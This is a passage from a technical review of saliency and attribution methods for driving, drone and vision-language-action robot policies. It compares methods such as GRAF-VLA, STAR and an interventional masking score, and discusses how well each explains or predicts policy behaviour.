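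They measured the quality of the maps only in a small grid game, where an agent fetches a green object. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the student's maps scored 0.997 at separating the agent and the object from empty squares. Plain gradients of the original policy scored 0.840, and blur maps scored 0.989. Guided backpropagation scored 0.993 without retraining, though it may act as an edge detector.

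For driving, the evidence consists of example images and tests with small input changes designed to mislead the policy. The student withstood these changes much better than the teacher did, and better than a student trained without the penalty. This fits the claim that the student is less sensitive to irrelevant pixels. But such attacks generally use the policy's gradients, which the training had reduced, so the attacks may also have been worse at finding harmful changes.

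### Maps of a planned path

Many newer driving systems output a planned path for the next few seconds instead of a single steering angle. Their developers call this path a trajectory, but a saliency map for it still explains only one decision, because the network produces the whole path from one set of inputs.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, explain the paths of three such systems, each with six cameras. They look for image regions that keep the path close to the original when everything else is covered, and change it substantially when covered. They then predict bad plans from three measures of how concentrated the resulting map is, assuming that relying on a small part of the scene is risky.

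The prediction works moderately well. Given a colliding path and a collision-free one, the score ranks the colliding path as riskier about 77% of the time, with similar results on new scenes. Using only the number and layout of visible objects gives 55% to 64%. The highest-scoring tenth of new cases contained about 40% of the worst tenth of paths, judged by distance from the human driver's path.

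Saliency maps can provide a useful warning even if no one can say what a particular bright region means. However, each map took 174 to 1,270 seconds to compute, which is still too slow for use on the road. The tests also used recordings, so the vehicle never drove the planned path and could not correct a poor plan a moment later.

These results also complicate the common view that more concentrated saliency maps are better. *TuringPAI* (2026) applies integrated gradients to the planned path of a system with seven camera views and compares two versions of its image network. One version's maps tend to concentrate more on key objects and less on sky and buildings. This would be an improvement under the common view, but Yang and colleagues treat concentration as a warning sign. The comparison is qualitative and doesn't settle which reading applies.

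In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) argue that saliency maps show where a driving model focuses but not what it has learned to represent. They break the model's internal activity into simpler features, estimate how much each one affects the scores for collision avoidance or obeying traffic lights, and suppress features associated with errors. Suppressing these features improved several driving measures without retraining. As with the edited CoinRun agent, this intervention gives better evidence than a saliency map does that the features affect decisions.

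The training reward can also change what a driving agent attends to. Benabdelouahad and colleagues compared agents with the same design and training data. An agent rewarded for following its route gave 33.5% of its attention to the route. Adding rewards for comfort, obeying the speed limit and keeping a safe distance reduced this to 16.4%. In 16 of 26 scenarios, the second agent also paid more attention to other road users when there was no danger, by an average of 151% across those 16. Because the comparison used only one agent per reward function, some of the difference may come from chance in training.

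### Drones and their backgrounds

In *Learning Vision-based Flight in Drone Swarms by Imitation*, Schilling, Lecoeur and colleagues (2019) trained drones to fly as a group using only their cameras. Each drone combines six greyscale images into a strip of 128 × 768 pixels, and its network outputs a 3D velocity. The network learned to imitate a flocking algorithm that is given every drone's position. Nine drones flew together in simulation and two in a real hall.

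Schilling and colleagues used Grad-CAM to make a heat map for the velocity command. The map was bright near the other drone, but it also highlighted some visual clutter, such as the hall's control room. It has only 8 × 48 positions, each covering 16 × 16 pixels, and the brightest area didn't line up exactly with the drone. Standard Grad-CAM also discards negative totals. This makes sense for the score of an image class but not for a velocity, where a negative number only means the opposite direction.

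A single heat map can't show whether the clutter affected the flight. Masking the control room in recorded images would show whether the velocity command changes, and masking it during a flight would show whether the drone still keeps its distance.

In an earlier study the reverse happened, and the background looked unimportant on the maps but mattered in a test. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *End-to-end Active Object Tracking via Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to follow a moving target in a video game. In a few example frames, gradient maps of the chosen action were bright mainly over the target, so the researchers concluded that the agent had learned to find it. When they changed the floor and ceiling, the average reward fell from 2,547 to 1,504. The agent usually kept the target in sight but followed it less accurately. The new surfaces may just have been unfamiliar, but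 a map that is dark over the background does not guarantee that the agent will perform as well when the background changes.

Recent work on drones still relies mostly on inspecting saliency maps by eye. *CMRL* (2026) uses Grad-CAM to compare two obstacle-avoiding policies that receive depth images. The new policy's maps respond more strongly to small and distant obstacles, which is consistent with its better flying but doesn't show that the stronger response is the reason.

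*Zero-Shot UAV Navigation in Forests via Relightable 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2026) presents attention maps from the middle layers of a policy that flies a drone between trees at 10 metres per second, and treats them as confirmation that the policy has learned to detect obstacles. The paper's flight tests are more convincing, but they measure the effect of training with varied simulated lighting, which raised the number of successful real flights at twilight from 3 out of 10 to 8 out of 10. The maps could be tested similarly by hiding or moving the trees they highlight and checking whether the drone changes course.

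## Robot policies built on vision-language models

Vision-language-action (VLA) models, such as the one Kim and Park tested, usually output a *chunk*, a list of actions for the next several steps. Each action is a set of continuous numbers for moving, turning and gripping. A chunk of 50 actions with eight numbers each has 400 outputs, which a saliency method has to reduce to a single number before computing a gradient.

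Saliency maps are easier to test when the policy chooses from a list of actions. *Explaining Navigation Decisions* (2026), which studies models that follow directions through buildings, masks the regions a saliency map highlights and measures how much less likely the chosen action becomes. A chunk of continuous actions has no comparable score ready to use.

### Denoising steps and steps in the world

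Many VLA models produce a chunk by *denoising*, which means starting from random numbers and refining them in several passes. In one common form, *flow matching*, training mixes a demonstrated chunk A with random noise ε:

$$A^\tau = (1-\tau)\,\varepsilon + \tau A, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1.$$

The network learns to predict A − ε, the difference between the demonstration and the noise. If one number starts at −0.4 and should end at 0.8, the difference is 1.2, and four equal steps take it to −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. *ScaleVLA* (2026) describes a model that uses four such steps and runs its large vision-language part only once per chunk.

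*GRAF-VLA* (Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis, 2026) studies Evo-1, a model that takes 32 denoising steps to plan 50 actions. A saliency map that covers all 32 steps explains only one decision, because the robot doesn't move during denoising and its cameras record nothing new, although papers often call the denoising sequence a trajectory. On one set of tasks, the robot carries out the first 15 actions of each plan and then looks again, so an episode of 400 actions would have 27 plans and 864 denoising steps.

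*DIA* (2026) trains robot policies by assigning credit to individual denoising steps. This is a separate problem from determining which of the robot's movements led to success.

A target that covers the whole chunk includes actions the robot never carries out, here 35 of the 50. A map could highlight a basket because the discarded actions would have moved the robot towards it.

### Turning a chunk into one number

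The simplest solution is to explain only part of the output. *Act to See, See to Act* (2025) applies Grad-CAM to the x and y position of the robot's gripper, so it doesn't explain the other outputs.

*STAR* uses the whole action. It averages the K actions in the chunk and projects the average onto its own direction:

$$u = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k, \qquad s = u^\top\, \mathrm{sg}\!\left(\frac{u}{\|u\|}\right).$$

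Here sg marks a quantity held constant during differentiation. The paper also adds a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The map is the size of the derivative of s with respect to each pixel.

Holding the direction fixed doesn't change the gradient, because a unit vector can only change at right angles to itself. The derivative of s therefore equals the derivative of ‖u‖, the length of the average action, so the map shows which pixels make the planned movement larger or smaller.

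Suppose the average action moves the gripper 3 cm right and 4 cm forward, a length of 5 cm. If brightening one patch adds 0.3 cm right and 0.4 cm forward, s rises by 0.5. If brightening another patch moves the gripper 0.4 cm less to the right and 0.3 cm further forward, the action changes by the same amount, but the derivative is zero because only the direction of movement changes. The map would therefore be dark over a patch that determines whether the arm heads for the bowl or the bottle. Projecting u onto a fixed direction from the bottle to the bowl would make the map highlight that patch.

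Averaging can also hide movement. A chunk that reaches forward 5 cm and then draws back 5 cm has an average of zero.

Agrawal and colleagues avoid that cancellation by squaring. They add up the squared outputs of the action head, the part of the network that does the denoising, over all T denoising steps:

$$\phi = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big\| f_\theta(Z_t, C, t) \big\|^2,$$

where $Z_t$ is the partly denoised chunk and C is the context, meaning the processed images, instruction and robot state. This answers a different question: which parts of the context affect the size of the action head's outputs while it refines the plan? Squaring weights large outputs more heavily, but the gradient of φ still misses a change that only turns an output.

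To get one map from one backward pass, they treat each $Z_t$ as a constant, which cuts the link between denoising steps, so they then need to add up all the steps. For example, suppose the first step sets a movement to $z_1 = b$, the bowl's position, and the second sets it to $z_2 = 0.9z_1 + 0.1c$, where $c$ is a cup's position. The final movement depends nine times as much on the bowl as on the cup, but with the link cut, the second step alone would attribute it only to the cup. Adding the first step includes the bowl again, and at $b = c = 1$ the gradient of $φ$ is 2 for the bowl and 0.2 for the cup.

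The sum can also credit an input that has no effect on the final movement. If the second step ignored $z_1$ and set $z_2 = c$, the bowl would have no effect but would still score 2, the same as the cup. Early outputs also depend heavily on the random starting noise, so comparing maps from several samples of that noise would be sensible.

To produce the map, GRAF-VLA multiplies each attention weight by the derivative of φ with respect to that weight, keeps the positive results, and combines them across layers. It does this once for the vision-language part and once for the action head, then mixes the two results with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so the part designed for denoising has only a small direct share in the map. GRAF-VLA also scales the image and instruction scores separately, so they can't be used to tell which of the two mattered more.

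### More gradient on the object, but not always more success

*STAR* mainly proposes a way to improve trained VLA models without retraining them. It also measures how much the network's internal activity changes when the target object in the image is covered. The change grew through the early and middle layers, then shrank near the output. The method smooths the updates across the last third of the layers so that more information about the object reaches the action.

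They used saliency to check whether the method worked. For the model π0.5, they calculated the share of the total gradient that fell on the target object, with and without the method. They tested five altered versions of LIBERO, the set of simulated robot-arm tasks that Kim and Park used, and the method raised the object's share in all five.

| What changed in the tasks | Success without STAR | Success with STAR |
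|---|---|---|
| Wording of the instruction | 92.8% | 92.6% |
| Appearance of objects | 66.2% | 67.0% |
| Starting positions | 9.2% | 7.2% |
| Goal or target object | 6.8% | 18.8% |
| Surroundings | 65.8% | 65.0% |

Success fell slightly in three of the five, even though the maps looked better in all of them. A larger share of gradient on the right object therefore does not reliably predict better performance. On a real robot, 19 of 40 attempts succeeded with the method and 17 of 40 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

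Covering the object gave a similar result to the gradients. The relative change in the network's activity near the output rose from 0.056 to 0.087. As controls, the researchers also covered background areas and scattered pixels of about the same total size. Going by their figures, the larger of these two control responses rose too, from about 0.031 to 0.044. So the method made the network more sensitive to changes in general, with a somewhat larger increase for changes in the object.

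Attention maps showed almost no difference with and without the method, although both the gradients and the masking test detected a change.

### Testing GRAF-VLA with the robot in motion

Agrawal and colleagues tested their maps in two ways. In the single-decision test, they masked the highest-scoring image regions and measured how much the planned chunk of actions changed, but the robot always carried out the original plan. In the closed-loop test, the robot carried out the plan made from the masked image, and they computed a new map and mask for each new camera image. They also ran both tests in reverse, keeping only the highest-scoring regions.

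They compared GRAF-VLA with random regions and with AGVP, which averages raw attention weights. The table shows success rates in the closed-loop test for 50 tasks from Meta-World, a simulated benchmark that uses one camera, and 40 tasks from LIBERO, which uses two cameras. The AGVP column uses attention from the early layers, which worked better than attention from all layers in most of these tests.

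| Test | Random regions | AGVP | GRAF-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World, top 10% masked | 65.8% | 35.4% | 18.8% |
| Meta-World, only top 30% kept | 12.6% | 22.8% | 47.8% |
| LIBERO, top 10% masked | 84.5% | 41.5% | 59.5% |
| LIBERO, only top 30% kept | 4.8% | 56.0% | 37.0% |
| LIBERO, only top 70% kept | 80.0% | 80.8% | 86.0% |

A lower success rate is better in the masked rows, and a higher one is better in the other rows. GRAF-VLA was clearly best on Meta-World. On LIBERO, AGVP did better when few regions were masked or kept. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that a second camera may let the robot make up for what is missing from the first.

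The comparison somewhat favours GRAF-VLA, because its settings were chosen by running the same kind of closed-loop test on all the tasks, with different random seeds, while AGVP was not tuned.

The single-decision test gave a different ranking on Meta-World. Masking the top 20% of regions moved the planned actions by 15.12 on average with AGVP and 14.75 with GRAF-VLA, and AGVP stayed ahead at 40%, 60% and 80%. But masking GRAF-VLA's regions caused far more failures than masking AGVP's at 10%, 30% and 50%. The regions that change the next plan most are not necessarily the ones the robot needs to finish the task, so the single-decision test alone would have favored the wrong method for explaining success.

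Some maps are also hard to interpret. When the instruction was to put a bowl on a plate, the word "bowl" scored highest at the start, but the brightest object in the image was a bottle. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the robot may have treated the bottle as an obstacle. Moving the bottle and rerunning the episode would test this.

Several maps also highlight an empty corner of the image. Image transformers are known to store information about the whole scene in patches with little content of their own. The researchers think this is the cause, in which case masking the corner should make little difference. They have not tested this directly.

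### Random masks and irrelevant regions

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, avoid choosing a target to differentiate. Their *Interventional Significance Score* (ISS) hides random parts of the image and records how much the predicted action changes. They divide the image into a coarse 7 × 7 grid and keep each cell with probability p, replacing the rest with a blurred copy. If $m_k$ is the k-th mask, with 1 where the image is kept and 0 where it is hidden, the score of region i is

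$$S_i = \frac{1}{N(1-p)}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \big\|\hat a_k - a^*\big\|^2\,(1 - m_{k,i}),$$

where $a^*$ is the original action, $\hat a_k$ is the action for the masked image, and N is the number of masks. In words, the score estimates the average squared change in the action when region i is hidden, whatever else is hidden with it.

An irrelevant region therefore doesn't score zero. Suppose hiding the bowl changes the action by 10 in squared units and hiding anything else has no effect. With p = 0.3, the value they used, the bowl scores 10 and a patch of wall scores 7, because the bowl is also hidden in 70% of the masks that hide the wall. The ranking is still right on average, but a map of the raw scores would make the wall look important. With only 100 masks, chance could also change the order of regions with similar scores.

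The *Nuisance Mass Ratio* (NMR) measures how much of the map falls on things that shouldn't matter. Zhang and colleagues divide each image into the robot, the objects and surfaces the task requires, and nuisance regions such as walls, reflections and unrelated objects. If $H_k$ is the set of highest-scoring pixels at cut-off k%, then

$$\mathrm{NMR}_k = \frac{|H_k \cap \text{nuisance}|}{|H_k|}.$$

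If 1,000 of the 5,000 brightest pixels lie on the wall, the ratio is 0.2.

After training on 18 simulated tasks, π0.5 had an average success rate of 59% on those tasks and 24% on 23 new ones, with 25 attempts per task for each of five random seeds. Tasks with a higher NMR had lower success rates. The correlation was −0.77 for the top 10% of pixels, the strongest result among five cut-offs.

Part of that correlation could reflect the difference between familiar and new tasks. But the success rates on the two groups imply that familiarity alone would give a correlation of about 0.49 in size, so NMR seems to add information. The evidence covers only 41 tasks and one model. It shows which tasks are hard for this robot, but not whether NMR could identify the better of two robots.

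The amount of background may also contribute. A random map's NMR would equal the share of the image covered by nuisance regions, so tasks with small objects have a higher baseline NMR, and small objects may also be harder to handle. Comparing each NMR with the nuisance share of the image would help separate the two explanations.

The background can also affect a policy's success. In *VLA-Trace* (2026), replacing the target object with background lowered π0.5's average success by 76 points, but masking the background also lowered success in every model tested. A policy may use the layout of the scene to locate objects, which may help when the layout stays the same but is risky if it changes.

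Zhang and colleagues also disturbed the nuisance regions in three ways and checked whether the maps changed more when the action changed more. The correlations were 0.64 to 0.78 for ISS and 0.49 to 0.64 for attention weights. This is some evidence for ISS, but a good map doesn't have to change whenever the action does. If the robot always follows a reflection on the wall, moving the reflection changes the action without making the wall any more or less important.

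They acknowledge that the squared change in action is a good measure of how far the policy's behaviour has shifted only if the policy has one main way of doing the task. If a robot can reach round either side of a bottle, a mask that switches it from left to right produces a large score even though both routes work. Researchers often choose denoising because it can represent such alternatives.

### What the offline design leaves out

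ISS compares the original and masked actions at each step of a fixed sequence of observations. The robot never executes the masked action, because a small change at one step would alter the next image, and by the tenth step it would be unclear whether a score reflected the current mask or the robot's new position.

The drawback is that the scores don't measure how a region affected the episode. As with the patch of glare, a region scores the same whether the robot corrects the resulting error or knocks over a glass. Distinguishing the two cases requires a rerun.

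NMR correlates with success and may predict that a robot will often fail at a task, but it doesn't show that the highlighted wall caused any particular failure. Testing that would require changing the wall and running the task again.

Each map took 5.18 seconds to compute, about 66 times as long as one ordinary prediction. Zhang and colleagues therefore compute maps at intervals and blend them to fill the gaps. The blended maps are estimates and could miss a region that mattered only briefly.

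### Several maps of one image

In an ordinary episode, the image and the policy's memory both change between steps, so it is hard to tell which one changed the saliency map. *Resolving State-Representation Mismatch* (Xiao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner whose memory changes while the image stays fixed. The planner receives one starting image and an instruction, then plans a full sequence of moves through a small grid world without receiving another image. After each move, it updates a *latent state*, which works like a recurrent policy's hidden state.

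The planner chooses from a short list of moves, so the score of the chosen move, before the softmax, can serve as the target. Let $a_p$ be the attention that the latent state gives to image patch p in one part of the network, and $g_p$ the derivative of the chosen move's score with respect to that attention. The map is

$$r_t(p) = \text{average over layers and heads of } \max(0,\; a_p\, g_p).$$

Every map covers the same starting image, but the bright regions move from one map to the next. They tend to fall on the walls near the planner's current position in mazes, and on nearby holes in a game with holes. In a task of carrying a printer to a table, they shift from the printer to the table after the planner picks the printer up.

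These are examples chosen for display, but another test supports the idea that the latent state tracks position. Xiao and colleagues trained a linear model to read the planner's position from the latent state, and it was exactly right more than 99% of the time in all three kinds of task. This shows that the latent state contains the position, but not that the maps correctly show how the planner uses it.

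Each map holds the latent state fixed, so it leaves out the starting image's indirect effect on the current move through the first latent state and the earlier moves. A patch that determined the route at the first move could therefore be dark in the map for the fifth. Each map is also scaled to its own maximum, so brightness can't show at which move the image mattered most.

The missing effect is easy to measure because this planner receives no feedback from the world while planning. One can change a wall in the starting image, run the planner again and compare the complete plans. A simulator is needed only to check whether the new plan works. To test the printer example, one could remove the printer from the stored image just after the planner picks it up. If the map is right, the rest of the plan should stay the same.
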